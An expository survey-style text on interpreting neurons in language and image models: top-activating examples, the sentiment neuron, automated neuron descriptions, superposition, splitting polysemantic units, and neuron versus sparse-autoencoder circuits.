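The experiments with people indicate that hypotheses about what a unit responds to need a lot of confirmation. In the 2021 study, participants guided by synthetic images still chose the wrong patch about a third of the time, although the researchers had placed the two patches to make the difference in the unit's response as large as possible. Photographs were about as useful for generating hypotheses and much faster to find. In the 2023 study, computing one set of synthetic images for a single unit took two to 90 minutes on a graphics card. Synthetic images are still worth computing when a unit may respond to a pattern that no photograph shows on its own.

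## Describing language-model neurons from their strongest text examples

Researchers have described neurons in language models mostly from passages of real text. Gradient ascent is awkward for text because text is a sequence of words or characters, and there is nothing halfway between two words. The doubts about using images this way also apply to text.

### Which units, and what counts as an example

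Early work used recurrent networks, which process text one character or word at a time. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that such a network tracks the context in a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. In a common type of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), each unit also has a memory cell. At every step, the cell's value changes from c to

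f·c + i·g,

where f and i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current character and its own previous state. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its value, and with f = 0 and i = 1, it takes the new value g. A cell could therefore track quotations by changing to 1 at an opening quotation mark, keeping that value, and changing to −1 at the closing mark. If a cell starts each line at 1 and then has f = 0.98 and i = 0, it falls to about 0.5 after 34 characters, so its value shows how long the line is.

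Transformers, the design behind current language models, process a whole passage at once. They split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) then process each token separately. Researchers usually study the neurons in the MLP layers. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define them using the formula for such a layer,

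output = f(x·W₁)·W₂,

where x is the token's list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. Each column of W₁ contains the incoming weights of one neuron, and f gives its activation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in x. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in total.

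A neuron has a separate activation at every token, much as a channel has one at every position in an image. To rank excerpts, researchers usually score each one by its highest activation at any single token. They also mark the activation at each token, because the excerpt's topic may be unrelated to the token with the highest activation. In a model that predicts the next token, an activation depends only on the current token and earlier text, so the text after the peak can't have caused it.

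### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found real cells like the two above. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed slowly until the next. Others switched on inside quotations, comments, or the condition of an "if" statement, and another became more active as indentation increased.

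During training, the gradient reached back only 100 characters, so the network received no direct signal about longer dependencies. Even so, the quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters.

Karpathy and colleagues displayed these cells by coloring every character in a continuous passage according to the cell's value. This is better evidence than a list of top examples because it also shows where the cell stays off. But they chose which cells to display, and Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of cells did anything interesting and interpretable.

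### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracked a more abstract property, sentiment. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fed the final values of all 4,096 cells into a simple classifier that labelled reviews as positive or negative. One unit contributed noticeably more to the classifier than the others.

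A threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy on IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the network stored almost all its information about sentiment in a single number.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive when the unit was held at 1, and all contained negative sentences when it was held at −1. Some of the latter also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The unit therefore affected what the network wrote. They did not know why a single unit represented sentiment so cleanly, but suggested that the LSTM's gates may play a role because they act on each cell separately. This resembles the explanation for image networks, where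 a rectifier acts on each unit separately.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment neuron. Using the same trained network, they fitted new classifiers with all the units, all but the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone. The first two datasets below contain short film reviews, the third product reviews, and the fourth full-length film reviews.

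| Units used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points, except on SST, where accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

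The sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient for classifying reviews but not necessary, because the other units carry much of the same information. Still, it is unusual for one number to do almost as well as 100. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their results show where the information is but not how much the model uses the unit to predict text. The experiment with generated reviews is better evidence of that.

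They also found that the classifier's prediction depended heavily on the last few words of a review. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review reduced the accuracy of the all-unit classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%. For the longer IMDB reviews, a similar drop required ten added words. Using each unit's average value over the whole text prevented most of this drop but lowered accuracy on unaltered short reviews. Where a unit is measured therefore matters even when its meaning seems clear.

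### One neuron, three apparent meanings

A consistent theme in a neuron's top examples may come from the dataset rather than the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs for a special token, and treated each number as a neuron, although these are not MLP neurons.

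The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and reported an event, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking objects out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have reached a clear interpretation that seemed well supported.

Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth dataset and checked how common this was. Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

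As with random directions in image networks, a list can look coherent just because similar inputs have similar activations. Each dataset also has its own clusters of similar sentences. Suppose a neuron has these typical activations:

| Dataset | Cluster | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | Song meanings | 0.9 |
| Quora | Mathematics | 0.6 |
| Quora | Jobs | 0.4 |
| Wikipedia | Dated events | 0.8 |
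| Wikipedia | Towns | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | Animals | 0.3 |

The top ten Quora sentences are all about songs, and the top ten Wikipedia sentences are all about dated events, even if the neuron represents neither.

Two measurements support this explanation. A simple classifier could identify which dataset most sentences came from using the 768 numbers, so the datasets occupy different regions. The top sentences were also closer to one another for neurons with an apparent pattern than for neurons without one. Unusual sentences contributed to the problem too. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. But the problem remained when the researchers removed these sentences.

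Some neurons nevertheless have a consistent meaning over their whole activation range, which their top ten sentences may not show. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. For 1.6% of neuron–token pairs, the token became steadily more common in all four datasets as activation rose, or steadily less common in all four. Judging from the rates in the separate datasets, only about 0.06% of pairs would do so if the datasets were unrelated.

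Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies MLP neurons that predict a particular next token, checks that each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of a varied text collection. This guards against themes that exist in only one source. But combining datasets before ranking can hide meanings. In the example above, a combined list would contain only questions about songs, so it is safer to rank each dataset separately as well.

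### Descriptions written and scored by a language model

Hundreds of thousands of neurons are too many to inspect by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4, a much more capable model, to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL and score the descriptions. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) gives the numbers for the first two steps.

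1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL, and record each neuron's activation at every token.
2. For each neuron, select the five excerpts with the highest activation at a single token.
3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give GPT-4 the description and some text without activations, and ask it to simulate the neuron by predicting the activation at each token.
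5. Score the description by the correlation between the simulated and actual activations.

Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives different numbers, 50,000 examples and the top 20, but describes the same procedure.

For example, if a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2 and the simulated ones are 0, 0, 10, 0, 5, 0, the score is about 0.82. The simulation matched the main peak, missed a weak activation and predicted one that did not occur. Doubling all the simulated values would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

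OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions raised the scores.

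A low score doesn't show that a neuron has no clear meaning. GPT-4 may have missed the theme, the neuron may respond to several things that don't fit in one short description, or the simulation may be poor even though the description is good. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score, in turn, may reflect the simulating model's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description.

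### Top excerpts and ordinary text

OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Ordinary text is a harder test because, as Bau Lab notes, neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random excerpt may contain no activation to predict.

Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. One of the neurons they found responded to "don't stop". Suppose such a neuron is active only when "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to the word "stop". In the neuron's top excerpts, every "stop" follows one of these words, so the description predicts the activations perfectly and scores 1. But if 100,000 tokens of ordinary text contain "stop" ten times, and only two of those follow "don't" or "won't", the same description scores about 0.45 on that text.

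Adding a few random excerpts to the test rarely reveals the problem. Five random 64-token excerpts have about a 2.5% chance of including one of the eight misleading uses of "stop", so the score would usually stay at 1. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same criticism of simulation scoring, which rewards a description for covering the neuron's activations but barely penalises it for covering too much else. A better test would deliberately include near misses, such as "stop" in other contexts.

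### New inputs and interventions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two stricter ways. The first treats a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept, and on no others. Suppose a neuron's description is "colors", and it activates on 60 of 100 phrases that mention a color and 40 of 1,000 that don't. It then fails to activate on 40% of the color phrases, and 40% of its activations are on phrases that don't mention a color. A correlation measured on top excerpts could be high despite both kinds of error.

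The other test treats the description as a causal claim. If the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, changing the neuron's activation should change what the model does with the concept. For instance, a researcher could run the model on a sentence about something red, set the neuron to the activation it has for "green", and check whether the model's output changes to match.

Huang and colleagues report that even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The error rates count directly against the descriptions. The lack of causal effect is harder to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information, as they did for sentiment. Huang and colleagues also question whether single neurons are the best level of analysis and whether ordinary language is precise enough for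 such descriptions.

OpenAI acknowledges that its descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. Two neurons that are active at full stops would have the same top examples and the same score even if one made later layers more likely to predict a capital letter and the other helped to count sentences.

### Newer methods and scores

Most later methods still start from top examples but change how they write or test the descriptions. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf group the tests into five families:

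| Family | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a model given the description can predict the activations |
| Input tests | Whether text that fits the description activates the neuron more than other text |
| Output tests | Whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's output as described |
| Similarity | How close descriptions are in meaning |
| Human judgement | Whether people find a description correct, clear or useful |

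Some simulation tests only require the judging model to predict whether an excerpt activates the neuron, which is easier than predicting an activation value for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five new scoring techniques, mainly for learned features, which can number in the millions in one model. For input tests, a common measure is the probability that a text matching the description activates the neuron more than a text that doesn't, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

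Simulation is still by far the most common test. The survey lists eleven studies that correlated simulated and actual activations, including one by Bills and colleagues, but only three that changed activations and examined the output. Feldhus and Kopf see a growing demand for causal tests.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that each neuron have a single description. One language-model agent drafts a broad description from the top examples, and others break it into simple conditions and group similar ones. Another agent then repeatedly rewrites each group's description, using the scores of earlier versions. The scores usually levelled off within five rounds.

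Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers in each of three models. The table gives the ranges of the layer averages.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer they tested. But these scores aren't comparable with those for GPT-2 XL, because in Liu and colleagues' scoring each description only has to match its own group of strongly activating texts, which is easier than matching everything the neuron responds to. The number of descriptions also depends on how the agents split and group the conditions, so the higher count for Llama doesn't prove that its neurons respond to more things. Even a correlation of 0.6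 accounts for only 36% of the variation in activation on the texts used for scoring.

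## Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to seemingly unrelated things. In 2013, for example, Girshick and colleagues found a unit that responded to both dog faces and dot arrays. The leading explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, so some units represent several things. Researchers have shown that this can happen in small networks trained on artificial data, but it is less clear how much of the mixing in real networks it explains.

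### Facets and unrelated meanings

A unit can respond to inputs that look very different without being polysemantic. For example, Nguyen and colleagues computed images that activate the output unit for "grocery store". Some showed rows of fruit, one showed a cashier, and another showed the front of the building from the car park. The network labelled two of these images "custard apple" and "fig" ahead of "grocery store". We know these are facets of one concept because the people who labelled the training photographs put scenes like these in the same class. Hidden units have no labels, so the researcher has to decide whether the things a unit responds to belong together.

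Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. It is hard to see a connection between these. In GPT2-Medium, a language model, they found a neuron that reacts strongly to commas in lists, but also to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired" and to some prepositions. They think Nguyen and colleagues (2016) and Olah and colleagues (2017) may have been the first to point out such units in image classifiers.

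Researchers usually find these units by noticing separate groups among the top examples, but groups that look unrelated may share a feature. Computed images suggested that Olah and colleagues' unit for dogs and a spoon responded to fur texture, and Mu and Andreas's unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes turned out to detect vertical rails. Dog noses and metal poles might also share something, such as a dark, shiny, rounded shape. Researchers could test this by showing the network that shape without a dog or a pole. A strong response would suggest that the unit detects a single shared feature. A weak response, together with strong responses to a dog's nose and a pole separately, would suggest that the unit responds to unrelated things, although the two might still share a property that nobody has thought of.

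### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis assumes that a network represents each feature of the input as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit far more that are almost at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the number of units. If a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has units, the features can't all have their own unit.

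When the directions representing two features are not quite at right angles, the features interfere, so activity in one looks like slight activity in the other. This interference matters less if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely present together. A rectifier can also remove small amounts of interference by setting anything below a threshold to zero. Representing features as overlapping directions has much in common with the coarse coding that Hinton and colleagues described in 1986.

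Later layers can still use mixed units. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A neuron in the next layer could add the two activations and subtract 1.5. If each neuron outputs 1 for anything it responds to, the result is 0.5 for a car wheel and −0.5 for a cat ear or a dumbbell. The rectifier sets negative values to zero, so only the car wheel produces a nonzero output.

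### What the toy model learned

Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They made up the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each input x is a list of feature strengths. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter one, h, and then reconstruct the original:

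h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of biases, and ReLU is the rectifier. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, and errors count more for features that the researchers designated as important.

They gave one such network five features and a list h of only two numbers. When the features were nearly always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the rectifier never represented more features than it had dimensions.

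An even smaller case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose there are two equally important features and h is a single number. The network could represent one feature perfectly and guess a constant for the other. Or it could store h = x₁ − x₂, reading the first feature as h when h is positive and the second as −h when h is negative. This works perfectly if only one feature is present. If both are at full strength, h is zero and the network misses both. The average squared errors are:

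| How often each feature is present | One feature ignored | Both features share h |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing a unit between features is better when each feature is present less than about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found a sharp switch of this kind in both their calculations and the networks they trained. The switch also depended on how important each feature was.

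They also varied which features occurred together. The networks tended to put features that always co-occurred at right angles, and features that never co-occurred in opposite directions along the same dimension. So the features that shared a dimension tended to be ones that never occurred together. If real networks behave similarly, the things one unit responds to may seem unrelated partly because they seldom appear in the same input.

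### Five features read through two units

The pentagon shows how overlapping features affect top examples. Five features are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle of radius 1, and the two coordinates are the activations of two units. When one feature is present at full strength, the units respond as follows.

| Feature | Angle | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.951 |
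| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |

If every input contains one feature at full strength, the second unit's top examples show only feature 2, although feature 3 also activates the unit, about 62% as strongly. The same happens if the two features are equally common and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature 3 never takes the unit above 0.588, so the top 19% of the unit's positive activations all come from feature 2. Someone could look through thousands of top examples and wrongly conclude that the unit detects only one feature.

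Activation maximization would return a mixture, as it did for the dog and the flower. If each feature's strength can range from 0 to 1, the search will turn on features 2 and 3 together and reach an activation of 1.539.

Projecting the same two numbers onto a feature's own direction works much better. The projection is 1 for the feature that is present and at most 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, for any other. Subtracting 0.309 and applying a rectifier removes the interference entirely, and dividing by 0.691 brings the correct feature back to 1. But a feature at half strength then gives (0.5 − 0.309)/0.691, or about 0.28, so this correction makes weak features look even weaker.

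The problem is worse when two features are present at once. If features 2 and 5 are both present, their vectors add up to (0.618, 0), which points in the direction of feature 1. The projection of this sum is 0.618 onto feature 1, which is absent, and 0.191 onto each of the two features that are present. The arrangement is useful only if features are rarely present together.

This example simplifies the model that Elhage and colleagues trained. Their network had a slightly negative bias, which removed some of the interference, and feature directions slightly longer than 1 to compensate. The example also treats the two coordinates as units, which is a more serious simplification because nothing in that network makes those two axes special.

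### Why single units are special in some layers

Suppose we turn the pentagon by 18 degrees. The reconstruction depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, so the network's outputs stay the same. But the second unit now responds at 1 to feature 2 and at 0.309 to each of features 1 and 3. Since the unit's responses can change this much without changing the network's outputs, it isn't worth looking for a meaning in the unit.

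In a layer with a privileged basis, the directions that correspond to single units differ from other directions, usually because a function such as the rectifier acts on each unit separately. For example, a rectifier turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0), which discards the second number. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the rectifier doesn't change. The information that the layer keeps therefore depends on how features line up with the units.

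The earlier pair of rectified units shows why this favours giving each feature its own units. Together they compute the size of x regardless of sign, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the same two units receive x + y, they compute |x + y|. For x = 1 and y = −1 this is zero, although |x| + |y| is 2. Sharing gives the right total only when x and y don't have opposite signs, and it doesn't show which of them is present. So if x and y are often present together, each needs its own pair of units. If they almost never are, sharing causes little error, and other units can help to tell them apart.

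Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 rectified units on this task with 100 features. Exact answers take two units per feature, so 40 units could handle only 20 features exactly. When features were present 30% of the time or more, every unit handled a single feature. At 3%, a few units each handled many of the less important features, while other units still handled one. At 0.1%, every unit was highly polysemantic. A privileged basis therefore encourages features to line up with units, but sparsity can outweigh this effect.

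Many units in these networks had a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for some others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker ones come from a much broader mix of features. This matches what researchers have seen in language models, where a neuron's top examples often suggest a clear theme that doesn't hold for its weaker activations.

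### Does superposition explain real networks?

Some observations of real networks fit the hypothesis. Image classifiers often have clear and mixed units in the same layer, as the toy networks did. The share of mixed units in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because complex features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. The hypothesis would also explain why Bau and colleagues found detectors for many more concepts after widening a layer.

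None of this is decisive. Nobody has a list of the features that a real network represents, so it is hard to show that they outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear which of their findings apply to real networks. *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models* notes that there are few concrete examples of what such computation looks like in practice, and its own example is a toy task, recognising valid pairs of first names and surnames. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

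*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other reasons a unit can be polysemantic. The simplest is that features are at right angles but don't line up with the units. For example, two features in a layer of two units could point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both would activate the first unit, even though there are as many dimensions as features and no interference. A network might also represent features nonlinearly, for example if a moderate activation of a unit meant one thing and a high activation meant another. Or it might use a compositional code with no separate features. A house number is a rough analogy, since a 7 in the middle doesn't stand for any particular kind of house.

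These possibilities call for different remedies. If features are at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the units, researchers only need to find the right rotation, and there are no more feature directions than units. If there is superposition, they need a larger set of overlapping directions, which sparse autoencoders try to find. Neither approach would work if the layer encoded features nonlinearly.

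The toy model's assumptions are another weak point. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, object that most work on superposition has assumed sparse and uncorrelated features. Under those assumptions, interference is just noise that the network has to minimise or filter out. Real features are often correlated, as beaks and feathers are. Elhage and colleagues did try correlated features, and found that two of them could merge into a single direction when the model had too few dimensions. If beaks and feathers merged this way, a unit that responded to the shared direction would respond to both, and most people would call that one concept.

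Black and colleagues question whether directions have fixed meanings. They multiplied all the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in one layer by the same number, which changed their size but not their direction. The network then classified the photograph as a cheetah. This could not have happened in a purely linear network, but in a network with rectifiers, larger activations can switch later units on or off, which changes how the rest of the network processes them.

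Black and colleagues propose dividing a layer's activations into regions called polytopes, within which each later unit either stays on or stays off. Inside one region, the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant, so a direction can have a stable meaning there even if it means something else in another region. They report that a group of these regions can have a single meaning where a direction has several. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and they admit that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions. Their opponents can also point out that scaling the activations often led to a related class, as with cheetah and cougar, so directions seem to keep much of their meaning.

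### Splitting a unit into its separate causes

Some researchers keep the original unit and try to separate the different things that activate it. In an early example from 2016, Nguyen and colleagues grouped a unit's top images, then computed a synthetic image for each group. In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues introduced PURE, which groups top examples by which units in the preceding layer caused the activation, rather than by how the images look. The idea is that a dog and a violin should activate a mixed unit through different earlier units. According to Bağcı and colleagues, PURE has two drawbacks. The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the split exists only in the analysis, so there are no new units to visualize or switch off.

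Their own method, DUNE, replaces the unit with several subunits.

1. Collect the image positions or patches that activate the unit most.
2. For each one, multiply every incoming activation by its weight, which gives the exact contribution of each earlier unit. Scale these lists of contributions to the same length.
3. Group similar lists with an algorithm that also determines the number of groups.
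4. Create one subunit per group. If an earlier unit contributes much more to some groups than to the rest, divide its weight among those groups' subunits. Otherwise, divide it equally among all the subunits.
5. Add the subunits together to recover the original unit's value.

Suppose a unit has incoming weights of 2, 1 and 1. Dogs produce incoming activations of 3, 0 and 1, so the contributions are 6, 0 and 1, which add up to 7. Violins produce activations of 0, 6 and 1, and the contributions are the same numbers. When the unit is split, the dog subunit gets weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit gets 0, 1 and 0.5. For a dog, the subunits output 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 7.

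Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on one layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. The score for how similar a unit's top images are rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. The score for how well a one-concept description predicts all of a unit's activations on the dataset, including weak ones, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. The best sparse autoencoder came close on this second score, at 33.0. The network's accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, while most of the alternatives lowered it.

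The unchanged accuracy does not show that the split is good, because dividing the weights at random would also give subunits that add up to the original. The score for descriptions is better evidence, and so is an experiment with a captioning model. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for the answer to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" This removed the object from the caption while preserving more of the other content than suppressing original units did.

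DUNE works on only some types of layer, and because it splits each unit separately, subunits of different units may represent the same concept. It starts from top examples, so it can miss features that activate a unit only weakly. In the pentagon, feature 3 never appears among the second unit's strongest activations, so it would get a subunit only if the researcher collected enough examples to include weaker ones. The grouping also doesn't distinguish unrelated meanings from facets of one meaning. Red and green peppers may well activate a "bell pepper" unit through different earlier units, and DUNE would then split a unit that has only one meaning.

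NeuronScope, the system that writes several descriptions for each language-model neuron, has this last problem too, because it groups fragments of descriptions rather than the top examples. An existing method had described one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B only as names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. Liu and colleagues list three meanings for it: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. All three are about towns, and the broadest includes the other two.

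They also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical. They show their descriptions side by side with those from the existing method but give no scores, so it is unclear whether three descriptions predict this neuron's activations any better than one.

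## Comparing neurons with learned features in current language models

Researchers can look for a new set of directions that covers a whole layer instead of splitting units one by one. Since 2023 they have mostly done this with sparse autoencoders, and many concluded that the learned features were easier to interpret than neurons. Several papers from 2026 find that neurons compare much more favorably with learned features than this earlier work suggested, at least for tracing how a language model arrives at its output.

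### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. It turns a layer's list of activations, x, into a longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = g(W_enc(x − c) + b),  x′ = W_dec f + c.

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and g is usually the rectifier. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry is a learned feature, with an encoder direction that determines when it activates and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction x′.

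The calculation that separated the pentagon's five features from the activations of two units is an encoder of this kind. If only feature 2 is present, at full strength, f is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder converts f back into the original activations, (0.309, 0.951). Each entry of f represents a single feature, even though both units respond to several.

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Researchers can therefore use it in place of the layer when they trace how a signal passes through the model.

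In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a very small language model with 512 MLP neurons. They found the learned features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Learned features also did better than neurons in later automated tests on larger models.

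Researchers usually interpret learned features as they do neurons, by reading the texts that activate them most, so the doubts about top examples apply to both. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives the example of a feature that seems to mean "God" but might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

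### A circuit of about 200 neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers had often built detailed circuits from learned features because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

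Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.

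To test a circuit, they used mean ablation and calculated two values:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

m₀ is the value of m when every neuron is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should contribute to the answer. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

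Both values were nearly perfect for a circuit of about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same quality.

Two changes produced this result. One was in how neurons were represented. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the output of the MLP layer, f(x·W₁)·W₂, in which the second weight matrix, W₂, called the down-projection, mixes the activations of all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, f(x·W₁), which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because only these activations have a privileged basis. Using the output is a little like rotating a layer before testing it, which Bau and colleagues had found to remove most of the concept detectors in an image network.

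The other change was a better way to choose the neurons. Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long, so researchers estimate each one's effect on m from gradients and keep the neurons with the largest effects. The usual estimate, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the activations for the two sentences in a pair. It needs a backward pass for each step and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one pass because it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given input.

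For example, Llama's MLP layers use a function that multiplies a number z by its sigmoid. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The function's slope there is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input would attribute 2.18 to z, more than the entire output. RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant 0.88, so it attributes 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 to z, which matches the output. These approximations affect only which neurons enter the circuit, because the researchers measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

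Results from two of Google's Gemma 2 models further support this finding. Agreement is a simple task, though, since the answer depends on one property of one noun. The comparison also depends on the particular sparse autoencoders used, and better ones might need fewer features.

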